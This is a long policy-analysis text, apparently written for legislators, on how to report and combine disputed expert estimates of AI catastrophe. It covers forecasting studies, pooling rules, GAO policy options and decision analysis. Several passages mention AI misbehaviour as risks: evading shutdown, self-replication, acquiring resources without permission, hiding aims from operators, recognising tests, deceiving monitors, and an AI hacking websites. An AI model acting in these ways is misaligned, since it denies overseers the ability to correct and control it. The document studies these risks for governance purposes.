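A witness might tell a committee that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent. That figure comes from the panel's ninth wave, but a legislator needs to know much more before using it.

| What to ask | The answer for this figure |
|---|---|
| What would have to happen? | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is far short of extinction |
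| By when? | 2100; the figure for 2030 is 1% |
| What does it assume? | Rapid progress by 2030; with slow progress it is 2% |
| Whose estimate is it? | The median of the panel's AI experts, so half of them gave a lower figure or the same one |
| How old is it? | May or June 2026, before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had accelerated |
| What is the forecasters' record? | Too low on some measures of AI progress, and untested on catastrophes |
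| What did they think governments would do? | They disagreed, and some expected early disasters to bring in protective measures |

Witnesses are least likely to volunteer whether their forecast assumes that governments will act, which can completely change what the number means. One expert might put the risk at 2 per cent because the danger seems small, and another because it seems so obvious that governments are bound to act. The second expert's low figure is no argument for inaction, since it depends on governments acting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that forecasts can also affect what happens. A frightening forecast might lead to laws that prevent it from coming true.

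For the same reason, a single probability is only limited help to a legislator deciding how to vote. To judge the Sanders and Casar ban, a legislator needs to know the chance of catastrophe both if the bill passes and if it fails. A witness who says 10 per cent in both cases may be deeply worried about AI but has given no reason to support the bill. A witness who says 1 per cent without the ban and 0.2 per cent with it has given one, and the committee can ask what accounts for the difference.

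## Handling estimates that disagree

Suppose one expert tells a committee that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20 per cent and another says 0.12 per cent. The committee should find out why they differ before it settles on a figure in between. If they are using different definitions, an assessor can fix that quickly. If they expect different things to happen by 2030, what happens by then will be evidence for one view over the other. If they expect much the same things to happen over the decade and disagree only about what comes later, early evidence will do little to resolve the disagreement.

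### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

Those two figures are the final medians of two groups that the Forecasting Research Institute brought together after its tournament. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project, which ran in April and May 2023, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 per cent in the tournament. The organisers expected the 11 "concerned" participants, a mix of AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), recommended many of the concerned group. "Existential catastrophe" meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for at least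 a million years.

Some readers had blamed the tournament's stalemate on a lack of real engagement, so this time the organisers made sure that participants engaged with each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. Participants and staff suggested about 250 ideas for cruxes. The participants then made forecasts on the most promising questions, spending ten minutes each on 33 of them and an hour each on four.

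The two groups' estimates hardly changed during the debate. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so for a reason unrelated to the debate: they said governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The groups also understood each other's arguments. When the organisers asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, each group's account of the other's case closely matched what the other group had written.

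Much of the disagreement seems to come from which outcome people treat as the default. Sceptics tended to list the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities. Concerned participants listed the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. With four steps at even odds, the sceptics' method gives about a 6 per cent chance of extinction, while the concerned group's gives about a 6 per cent chance of survival. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely beside something much cleverer than they are.

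### What each side expected to change its mind

The best crux Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The three times Anthropic's AI hacked real websites would not be enough, because the evaluator must find all three abilities. The researchers work through the answers of two participants, given the aliases Blake (a sceptic) and Yael (from the concerned group).

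| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that evaluators find the three abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The two estimates start 22.7 percentage points apart. The gap grows to about 30 points if evaluators find the abilities and shrinks to about 19 if they don't. Weighted by how likely the pair think each case is, the expected gap is between 21 and 22 points. The strongest crux in the study was therefore expected to remove about 5 per cent of this pair's disagreement, mostly because Yael's estimate would fall if evaluators didn't find the abilities.

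The gap can also be measured as a ratio. If evaluators found the abilities, the median sceptic would go from 0.1 to 1 per cent, while the median concerned participant would stay at 25 per cent. The gap would shrink by only 0.9 percentage points, but the ratio would fall from 250 to 25. The sceptic's move would matter a good deal to someone deciding whether the risk exceeds half a per cent.

A legislator can also use this question to decide which group to believe. The median concerned participant gave a 25 per cent chance that evaluators would find the abilities, and the median sceptic gave 1 per cent. If evaluators find them, the evidence favours the concerned group by 25 to 1, and an observer who had trusted both groups equally should then favour it by about 96 to 4. If evaluators don't find them, the same observer should favour the sceptics, but only by about 57 to 43. The question is far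 more informative than waiting for a catastrophe not to happen. But the answer is evidence about how dangerous AI's abilities become, and someone could be right about that and wrong about extinction.

Apart from this question, the groups wanted to know different things.

- Sceptics would be most influenced by other superforecasters becoming worried, followed by progress in technologies capable of killing everyone.
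- Concerned participants would be most influenced by three of five named alignment researchers halving their own estimates. The median concerned participant would then drop to 6 per cent. The median sceptic would not move at all.
- A theoretical solution to the problem of controlling AI's goals, accepted by most people who had thought carefully about it, would bring the median concerned participant down to 2 per cent. It too would leave the median sceptic unmoved.

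Several subjects common in public debate made no difference to the median member of either group, including faster economic growth in the United States by 2030 and a federal requirement to test AI before release. Participants also disagreed about how to interpret some evidence. If AI pushed world growth above 15 per cent in any year before 2070, ten participants would think catastrophe more likely, because AI would be so powerful, and eight would think it less likely, because people would evidently be controlling it.

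The answers are also unstable. One question was about two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant said they would raise their estimate to 37 per cent if this happened. After an hour's thought, the median answer was 17 per cent, lower than the group's starting point, and individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 per cent. People also predict their own reactions badly. Concerned participants mostly expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several later lowered theirs because of policy. An assessor should treat a list of cruxes as things to watch, and ask the experts again when one of them happens.

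### Arguments made in public

Rosenberg and colleagues needed 22 willing people and two months, whereas *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) used arguments that people had already made. The researchers took eight years of interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast and had language models break each guest's case into premises, including unstated ones. The models labelled each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value. The researchers then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 7,526 of these the conclusions contradicted each other, and the models looked for the "root" disagreements, meaning those that did not follow from another disagreement.

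| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected if people disputed all kinds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Causal belief | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Differing definitions explain the small remaining part of the disagreement. One pair is Yann LeCun, an optimistic AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimistic one. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects powerful AI to arrive gradually, with good systems holding bad ones in check, whereas Yampolskiy thinks humanity would get no second attempt if control failed.

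A method based on transcripts may miss people's values, because people rarely state them in an interview. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models also recovered unstated premises, and that Rosenberg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by talking to people for months. The same method attributed about a third of the disagreements over AI companions to values, so it can find value disputes. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, though this tested only the extraction, not the sorting of disagreements.

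Podcast guests are an unusual sample, however, and they were mostly discussing what AI will do. Legislators have to decide how much delay a given risk justifies, and people who agree about the risk can still disagree about that. The result suggests only that experts' estimates differ mainly because they disagree about causes and predictions. An assessor can therefore help with the estimates by commissioning experiments and asking for explicit mechanisms, but should expect more disagreement about values when the subject turns to a ban.

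### Disputes about progress and disputes about consequences

Any forecast of AI's effects combines a judgment about how capable AI will become with a judgment about what effects that would have. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated the two with a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They asked 69 economists how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, using much the same scenarios as the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. The economists also forecast US economic growth, both overall and in each scenario, and gave ranges for their overall and rapid-progress forecasts.

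The variance across all these forecasts has four sources. The figures here are for average growth in the five years to 2030.

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

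Disagreement about consequences accounts for over 50 times as much of the spread as disagreement about AI progress. The economists' individual uncertainty is larger than either, so a chart of only their best guesses would leave out most of the uncertainty.

Despite the 0.3 per cent figure, economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave it a chance of 6.7 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. But the median growth forecast was 3.3 per cent a year with rapid progress and 2.5 per cent overall, so raising the probability from 6.7 to 20 per cent adds only about 0.1 percentage points to expected growth. Growth forecasts for the rapid scenario varied much more, with the middle half ranging from 2.9 to 4.5 per cent.

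The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite in 2025, that people disagree about the AI and not about the economics. Karger and colleagues accept that their method could count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics, since two economists may have imagined different systems under the heading "rapid". Judging by the economists' written reasons, they doubt that this happened much. Their sample may also have missed the people in the industry with the most extreme expectations.

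The same division can be applied to estimates of catastrophe. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, participants estimated the chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median was 90 per cent among sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned group. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the groups' medians imply that the chance of catastrophe once it arrives is roughly 0.13 per cent for sceptics and 23 per cent for the concerned group. Nearly all of the gap would then be about the consequences of such AI. These figures are only a rough guide, because the medians may come from different people.

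But the answer depends on which milestone the assessor picks. The participants also estimated when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected AI to struggle for a long time with physical work and with some remaining tasks that need people. Measured against that later milestone, much of the disagreement is about the pace of progress. The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life much worse. A legislator who sees only the estimates for 2100 might think the sceptics regard AI as harmless, when many of them think it is dangerous but will develop slowly.

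### Three ways to combine the numbers

Once the reasons for the disagreement are clear, an assessor has to decide whether to pool the estimates, or combine them into one number by a stated rule. Three rules are common.

The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by the number of experts. For estimates of 20 and 0.12 per cent, it gives about 10.1 per cent.

The median is the middle estimate when the estimates are listed in order, or the midpoint of the middle two if there is an even number of them.

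The geometric mean of odds works with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The assessor multiplies the experts' odds together, takes the root (the square root for two experts, the cube root for three) and converts the result back into a probability:

0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 and 0.0012 ÷ 0.9988 ≈ 0.0012

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173

0.0173 ÷ 1.0173 ≈ 1.7 per cent

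The combined estimate of the same two experts is thus either 10.1 per cent or 1.7 per cent, depending on a choice that few readers of the report will notice. The choice matters much less when the experts' estimates are close together, as the last row of this table shows.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 20% and 0.012% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
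| 20% and 0.0000001% | 10.0% | 0.002% |
| 31.5% and 15% | 23.3% | 22.2% |

The arithmetic mean barely reflects how confident the sceptic is. A sceptic who became ten times more confident would lower it by less than a tenth of a point. The geometric mean is too sensitive to very low estimates. One such estimate can pull it almost to zero, and an estimate of zero makes it zero regardless of the other estimates. One of Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics did begin with an estimate of 0.0000001 per cent.

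The median resists extreme answers, but it can be unstable when a panel has two equal camps. If 11 people all said 0.12 per cent and 11 all said 20 per cent, one more sceptic would make the median 0.12 per cent, and one more concerned member would make it 20 per cent. The real groups were less uniform. At the end of the project, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2 per cent and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4, so the median of all 22 was 2.2 per cent. An extra member could have moved it no lower than 2 and no higher than 2.4, but the two most moderate people on the panel had determined it. The arithmetic mean for the same 22 people was about 12 per cent.

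### Whether to pool at all

The case for pooling starts with how forecasts are scored. A common method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If no catastrophe happens, the expert at 20 per cent scores 0.04 and the one at 0.12 per cent scores almost zero, an average of 0.02, while the arithmetic mean of their forecasts scores about 0.01. If a catastrophe happens, the experts' scores average 0.819 and the mean forecast scores 0.809. Under this rule the mean forecast can never score worse than the experts' average, so someone with no idea whom to trust does better, on average, to pool the forecasts than to pick an expert at random.

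Forecasting records support the same conclusion. Taking the median greatly improved accuracy on the early questions in the institute's tournament. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues found that a version of the geometric mean of odds, adjusted further towards 0 or 100 per cent, beat several other common rules for combining forecasts on geopolitical questions. This adjustment helps because forecasters often have different evidence, and someone who had all of it would be more confident than any of them.

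A stated rule for combining estimates also has a practical advantage, because people can at least inspect it. Without one, legislators who receive 22 estimates will still combine them somehow, perhaps by remembering the most vivid witness or the one from their own side.

David Keith, who studied climate and energy policy, made the main case against combining experts' estimates in "When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?" (1996). He argued that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. A year earlier, he and Granger Morgan had published 16 climate scientists' estimates of how much the world would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Most gave central estimates of a few degrees, but one gave a fraction of a degree with a very narrow range. Averaging all 16 would give that scientist's theory a weight of one-sixteenth only because 16 people took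 part. Averaging the estimates from Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups would give each group a weight of one-half only because the organisers recruited 11 people for each.

Morgan developed the point in "Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy" (2014). Where experts hold different models of how the world works, he preferred to run the analysis separately with each expert's judgement and see whether the conclusion changed. An air-pollution study that he and colleagues published in 1984 shows why. Atmospheric scientists differed little about how sulphur from coal-fired power stations changed as it travelled, but health scientists differed enormously about how much harm it did. A single pooled estimate of deaths would have hidden that disagreement, which showed that the next research grant would be best spent on health effects.

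Pooling across different models can also produce answers that every expert rejects. In the earlier example, Experts A and B both put the overall danger at 10 per cent. A multiplied 40 per cent for highly capable AI by 25 per cent for the threat, while B multiplied 10 per cent by 100 per cent. An assessor who averaged their answers to each part would get 25 per cent and 62.5 per cent, which multiply to nearly 16 per cent.

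The two sides of this argument mostly address different questions. Pooling has worked well where forecasters share a rough understanding of the subject, hold different pieces of information and soon learn the outcome, as with next year's benchmark scores. Extinction by 2100 doesn't meet these conditions, and the evidence that pooled forecasts are more accurate doesn't carry over to it, because nobody has any outcomes to check. The arithmetic about squared errors still applies, but it shows only that a pooled estimate can be expected to beat that of an expert picked at random. An assessor could reasonably pool estimates of next year's AI capabilities and keep estimates of catastrophe separate. If a committee insists on one number for catastrophe, the assessor should report it under at least two pooling rules, next to the estimates that went into it.

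### How the International AI Safety Report words disputes

Most official assessments deal with disagreement in words. The leading example for AI is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments asked for at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. It drew on more than 100 experts, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers had full control of the text and made no policy recommendations. The report also involved people on different sides of the dispute, with Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan as senior advisers and Sayash Kapoor in the writing group.

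The executive summary is at its best on jobs, where it presents both the dispute and the evidence so far. It reports that some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others think automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. The evidence it cites shows no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. The passage would be even better if it indicated how many economists take each view, or how large a loss they have in mind.

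The summary describes it as plausible that AI progress to 2030 could stall, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, and gives a reason for stalling and one for acceleration. This is balanced, but "plausible" can mean any probability from 5 to 95 per cent. Bengio and colleagues supplement the summary's description with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the OECD.

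Loss of control is the subject closest to superintelligence. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report's full text cautions that experts' views on its likelihood vary widely. The executive summary's paragraph on loss of control omits this, so a legislator who reads only the summary will not learn that experts disagree. That paragraph states that current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas, and that models increasingly recognise tests. The first edition, in January 2025, was more helpful. It distinguished experts who thought loss of control implausible, those who thought it likely, and those who thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because of its severity.

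Bengio and colleagues also state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including the chair. This probably made it easier for people who disagree to work on one document, but it also means readers cannot tell which sentences Hinton or Narayanan would have written differently.

### False consensus and false balance

Assessors who smooth over a dispute create a false consensus. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected a sea level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets, because scientists did not understand it well enough to agree on a figure. The panel disclosed the omission, but readers could easily mistake 59 centimetres for a worst case. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues complained that year, in "The Limits of Consensus", that the panel's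 search for agreement had led it to play down the outcomes planners most needed to consider.

The opposite mistake is false balance, which means presenting a lopsided question as an even one. For "Balance as Bias" (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined climate coverage in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Just over half the articles in their sample gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming, long after most climate scientists had stopped considering the two equally likely.

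An assessor can resolve much of the disagreement by splitting the question in two. Bengio and colleagues write plainly that the AI systems of early 2026 lacked the capabilities to escape all human control, so that question is not evenly contested. Experts do disagree about whether later systems could escape, and their views span the whole range.

Describing that spread as two camps, with experts "divided between 0.12 and 20 per cent", would distort it, even though both numbers are accurate. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to study a disagreement, so they chose people below 1 per cent and people they expected to be above 10 per cent, and left out almost everyone in between. The median AI expert in the tournament put the chance of extinction at 3 per cent and would have fitted neither group.

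In an official report on superintelligence, false consensus is probably a greater danger than false balance. A text that has to get past dozens of reviewers tends towards sentences that nobody objects to, and a pooled probability similarly hides the disagreement between individual estimates. False balance may well be more common in hearings and newspapers, where one optimist faces one pessimist.

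### A format for reporting disagreement

A useful report would show each group's estimates separately, along with its members, their reasons, and what they expect to see that other groups do not. Rosenberg and colleagues' results could fit on half a page in this format.

| | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Who they are | 9 superforecasters and 2 domain experts, all below 1% in the tournament | 11 AI safety researchers and generalists, chosen because they were expected to be above 10% |
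| Existential catastrophe by 2100: median | 0.12% | 20% |
| Lowest and highest estimates | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Main reason | Many things would have to go wrong, and killing everyone is hard | Many things would have to go right, and nobody knows how to control such a system's goals |
| Chance that evaluators find the three dangerous abilities by 2030 | 1% | 25% |
| Median estimate of catastrophe if they do | 1% | 25% |
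| Median estimate if they do not | 0.1% | 22.8% |

The last three rows date from partway through the project, before the concerned group's median fell to 20 per cent. The report should group people by real differences in their reasons. If the estimates form a continuous spread, it should show each one as a dot on a chart rather than invent camps. The chart should also include people who fit no group.

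Ranges need the same care as single figures. Karger and colleagues combined their economists' ranges in two ways. In the rapid scenario, the medians of the economists' low and high values put growth by 2030 between 1.2 and 5.5 per cent. Mixing their individual distributions raised the top of the range to 6.4 per cent, because the mixture keeps the forecasts of very fast growth. They used the medians for their main results, since these may well be more accurate, and the mixture to show disagreement. They point out that methods designed to produce a well-calibrated combined forecast will remove the differences between forecasters. An assessor writing for a legislature has to decide whether a chart is meant to give an accurate combined forecast or to show disagreement, and label it accordingly.

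The row about future observations is the easiest to leave out, because it requires another round of questions after the estimates are in. Each entry should name an event, a date and someone who will judge whether the event has happened. Both groups should give their probabilities in advance, since otherwise either group could decide afterwards that it had expected the result. If the groups can't find any event on which their forecasts differ, the report should make this clear to legislators.

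## Writing policy options when the probabilities are disputed

A committee that has read both groups' estimates still has to vote, and neither group is likely to change its mind before then. The assessor's remaining job is to set out Congress's options and explain how each would turn out if the sceptics were right and if the concerned group were right.

### GAO's three stages

A policy option is a course of action that an assessor describes and analyses without recommending it. GAO makes recommendations in its audits, but in some technology assessments it instead offers options to agencies, standards bodies and companies as well as to Congress. GAO's handbook divides the work of developing these options into three stages.

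1. Set the scope. The team decides whether to offer options at all. If it does, it drafts a policy objective, a statement of what the options should achieve, which must not be biased for or against any course of action. It also records what it has left out.
2. Design the analysis. The team lists possible options from the literature and early conversations with experts, drops those outside the scope, and chooses how to compare the rest. GAO suggests cost, legal implications, size of effect, time frame, uncertainty, effects on different groups and unintended consequences, among others.
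3. Analyse and present. The team describes the opportunities and drawbacks of each option and does not rank them overall.

The rule against ranking makes sense because options do well on different measures. A testing programme might be cheaper than a pause but prevent less harm. To rank them, the team would have to decide how much money a given amount of safety is worth, and it has no special authority to decide that.

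GAO accepts that the effects of a policy can be distant and hard to estimate. It suggests giving a best, a likely and a worst case for each option, with the assumptions behind them. This works if experts roughly agree on what is likely. They disagree about superintelligence, so anyone who writes a single likely case sides with one group of experts. A report should give a likely case for each group.

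A full list of options would include the main parties' proposals: no new law, compulsory testing, approval before each step up in capability, a pause with an expiry date, a permanent ban and an international agreement. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses a proposed slowdown and new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The list should therefore also include a voluntary slowdown, which doesn't need Congress, with an analysis of what would happen if one company pulled out.

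### How the objective decides the menu

The handbook quotes objectives from two GAO reports. One was to find options that could maximise the benefits and mitigate the challenges of using AI tools in patient care. The other was to achieve the expected capabilities and uses of 5G mobile networks in the United States. The second objective assumes that the country should have the networks, so an option to build fewer of them would fail by definition. This probably did little harm for 5G, but a similar objective for superintelligence would assume an answer to the main question, which is whether to build it.

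GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out a procedure for writing policy options when the objective is to compete. Two Democratic and two Republican senators had asked for a way to judge how the United States compares with other nations in AI. Under the procedure, analysts first choose a goal, such as high-wage jobs, national security or influence over global standards. They then look for "drivers", the conditions that help a country reach the goal, and "signals", the evidence that it is getting there. After analysing the data, they write options that would strengthen the weak drivers.

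GAO illustrates this with the example of a country that wants to export more AI. The analysts rank countries by their influence over global AI standards, find that their own country does badly on collaboration, and suggest a public-private partnership with resources for smaller firms and nonprofits. This is a sensible answer to their original question.

A pause would have little chance of being included among such options. GAO counts a nation as competitive if it performs as well as or better than others, so a country that paused while others continued would be falling behind. GAO also says analysts should consider undesired outcomes. Its three examples are rising energy demand, lost jobs and cyberattacks, and do not include loss of control. The remedies it suggests, such as more efficient hardware and retraining, all let development continue. The 24 experts who attended GAO's meetings on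 the framework included employees of NVIDIA, Microsoft and Anthropic, though GAO checked all 24 for conflicts of interest and none were reported.

The framework is reasonable given that the senators had asked about competitiveness. But a committee might mistake its options, which were written to help the country compete, for a complete list of what it could do about AI.

S. 2938, by contrast, calls for options to prevent or manage superintelligence. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) lists what the Energy Department's later recommendation could include, such as standards, certification, licensing, monitoring and a new agency. Every item on the list adds to federal oversight, and none would leave the law unchanged. MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, supports the bill but sees a different gap in it, since the department would not have to explain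 how to prevent or manage superintelligence built abroad.

A more even-handed objective might be to find policies that reduce the chance and severity of catastrophe from superintelligence, and to show what benefits, freedom and national security would be lost under each. A ban can do well at reducing the risk, and leaving the law unchanged can do well at limiting those losses. An assessor can test any draft objective by checking that each seriously proposed option could succeed on some part of it.

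### A worked example with invented losses

A simple example with three policy options and two possible worlds shows how a disputed probability affects the choice. Superintelligence would be safe in one world and unsafe in the other. One of the options, staged permission, requires developers to get approval before each increase in capability. The losses are made up, in arbitrary units, and nobody has measured anything like them.

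| Option | Loss if superintelligence is safe | Loss if it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit | 10 | 0 |
| Permit | 0 | 1,000 |
| Staged permission | 3 | 200 |

Prohibiting a safe system loses 10 units of benefits, such as cures that people would have had sooner. Staging loses some of those benefits through delay, and prevents four-fifths of the harm from an unsafe system. If p is the probability that superintelligence is unsafe, the expected losses are:

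Prohibit: 10 × (1 − p)

Permit: 1,000 × p

Staged permission: 3 × (1 − p) + 200 × p

Permission has the lowest expected loss when p is below about 0.4 per cent, staged permission when p is between about 0.4 and 3.4 per cent, and prohibition when p is higher. The next table applies these thresholds to the median sceptic's 0.12 per cent, the concerned group's 20 per cent, and the two figures obtained by pooling those estimates under different rules.

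| Probability of danger | Prohibit | Permit | Staged permission | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptics) | 10.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 | Permit |
| 1.7% (geometric mean of odds) | 9.8 | 17.0 | 6.3 | Staged permission |
| 10.1% (arithmetic mean) | 9.0 | 101.0 | 22.9 | Prohibit |
| 20% (concerned group) | 8.0 | 200.0 | 42.4 | Prohibit |

An assessor who reported only a pooled figure would therefore be choosing between staging and a ban by picking a pooling rule. The thresholds are more useful to a committee than either pooled figure. Given these losses, a member who puts the danger at 5 per cent should vote the same way as one who puts it at 50 per cent.

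People who would rather not use a probability when experts differ this much can compare options by regret. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best option would have been. If superintelligence is safe, permission is best, so prohibition has a regret of 10 and staging a regret of 3. If it is unsafe, prohibition is best, so permission has a regret of 1,000 and staging a regret of 200. Prohibition's largest regret is 10, the lowest of the three options, so someone who wants to minimize their largest possible regret would choose it.

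This rule avoids the argument about probability by ignoring probability. It would favour prohibition even if everyone agreed that the chance of disaster was one in a billion, so it is a poor guide to dangers that are merely imaginable. It also depends even more heavily on the losses someone has entered in the table.

### Changing the losses

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and shows which option then does best.

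| Assumption | 0.12% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 20% | Smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original losses | Permit | Stage | Prohibit | Prohibit | Prohibit |
| Prohibiting a safe system loses 300 | Permit | Stage | Stage | Stage | Stage |
| Staging prevents only a tenth of the harm | Permit | Prohibit | Prohibit | Prohibit | Prohibit |
| Foreign developers have an even chance of causing the same harm anyway | Permit | Stage | Prohibit | Prohibit | Prohibit |
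| Foreign developers are certain to cause it | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |

The second row would suit someone who expects a safe superintelligence to end most disease. In that row, staging beats a ban as long as the probability of disaster is below about 60 per cent, and it also has the smaller maximum regret.

In the third row, staging is a bad compromise because it delays the benefits and still lets most of the harm through. If the other two options keep their original figures, staging must prevent more than 30 per cent of the harm to be the best choice at any probability. A legislator who likes staging because it sounds moderate should ask for evidence that it would prevent that much.

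The last two rows cover foreign rivals. If rivals have an even chance of causing the harm whatever Congress does, the two thresholds roughly double, to 0.7 and 6.5 per cent, and the choice stays the same for all four estimates. If rivals are certain to cause it, a ban makes the United States give up benefits without preventing the harm. Opponents of a ban often argue as though rivals were certain to cause the harm, but their evidence may support only the even chance. Both rows assume that American policy does not affect what other countries do, whereas Sanders and Casar hope to influence those countries by seeking international agreements.

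Estimates could replace some of the invented losses. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. Insurers could probably produce useful figures for a week without power in a large city, because lost wages and damaged equipment have prices. They could do much less to estimate the loss from human extinction, so the largest number in the table would remain a judgement.

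### Looking for options that hold up across many models

Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed robust decision making at RAND for deep uncertainty. Analysts usually settle the probabilities first and then look for the best policy. In robust decision making, they start with the policies, test each one against hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and find the combinations in which it does badly. They then change the policy to cope with those and test it again. They are looking for a policy that does tolerably well across many models, even if it is the best in few of them.

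In 2010, Lempert and David Groves described a real use of the method with a water agency east of Los Angeles. The agency's plan did badly mainly when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut the supply of imported water, and less rain soaked into the ground, all at the same time. Managers didn't have to agree on how likely this was. They could begin with cheaper measures, such as using water more efficiently, and add others if supplies ran short.

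The five assumptions and four probabilities in the last table make 20 cases, which is enough for a toy version. Suppose an option is tolerable if its expected loss is within 15 units of the best option's. Staged permission is then tolerable in 17 cases, prohibition in 16 and permission in 12. With a margin of 10 units, prohibition is tolerable in 16 cases, staged permission in 15 and permission in 10. The order of the top two therefore depends on an arbitrary margin, and would also change if someone added more cases in which prohibition led to a large loss.

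The conditions under which each option fails are more informative than the number of failures. Prohibition fails only in the row where a ban loses 300. With the wider margin, staging fails only when the danger is 10.1 per cent or more, and mostly when its checks work badly. Permission fails at 10.1 and 20 per cent in every row except the one where foreign developers are certain to cause the harm. A committee could therefore learn more about a ban by studying how large the lost benefits would be, and about staging by studying whether the checks would catch a dangerous system.

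Analysts can also use the cases where an option fails to improve it. If stricter monitoring raised the loss from staging a safe system from 3 to 5, but cut the loss from an unsafe one from 200 to 50, staging would have an expected loss of 14 at a danger of 20 per cent. The gap between staging and prohibition would fall from 34 to 6. GAO already encourages similar checks in its competitiveness framework, where analysts test whether a ranking of nations holds when the data and weights change.

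Even 10,000 modeled risk cases give little reassurance if they all assume that a superintelligence could not deceive its monitors.

### Triggers

Staged permission needs rules for when to go ahead and when to stop. A trigger is an observable event, fixed in advance, that brings a stated policy into force. Triggers can help people who disagree about the future agree on a law. Suppose a pause that would cause a loss of 10 units took effect only if evaluators found the three dangerous abilities that Rosenberg and colleagues asked about. The median sceptic, who gave this a 1 per cent chance, would put the law's expected loss at only 0.1 units. Concerned participants would get a pause in the circumstances that worried them most.

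Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, offer warning signs that could serve as a starting point. Using a method intelligence agencies use to warn of major threats, they list kinds of behaviour to watch for, such as hiding aims from operators, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission, and grade the situation from 0 to 5. At the lower levels, the behaviour appears only in research, or occasionally in products. At the highest level, people can no longer correct the system and harm is occurring on a large scale.

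Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that every kind of behaviour on their list has already appeared somewhere, so appearance alone can't be the trigger for a policy. A workable trigger would have to specify the frequency, severity and setting of the behaviour. They leave concrete countermeasures to later publications. Congress would have to attach a policy to each level, name someone to decide when AI has reached it, and say what would end the policy.

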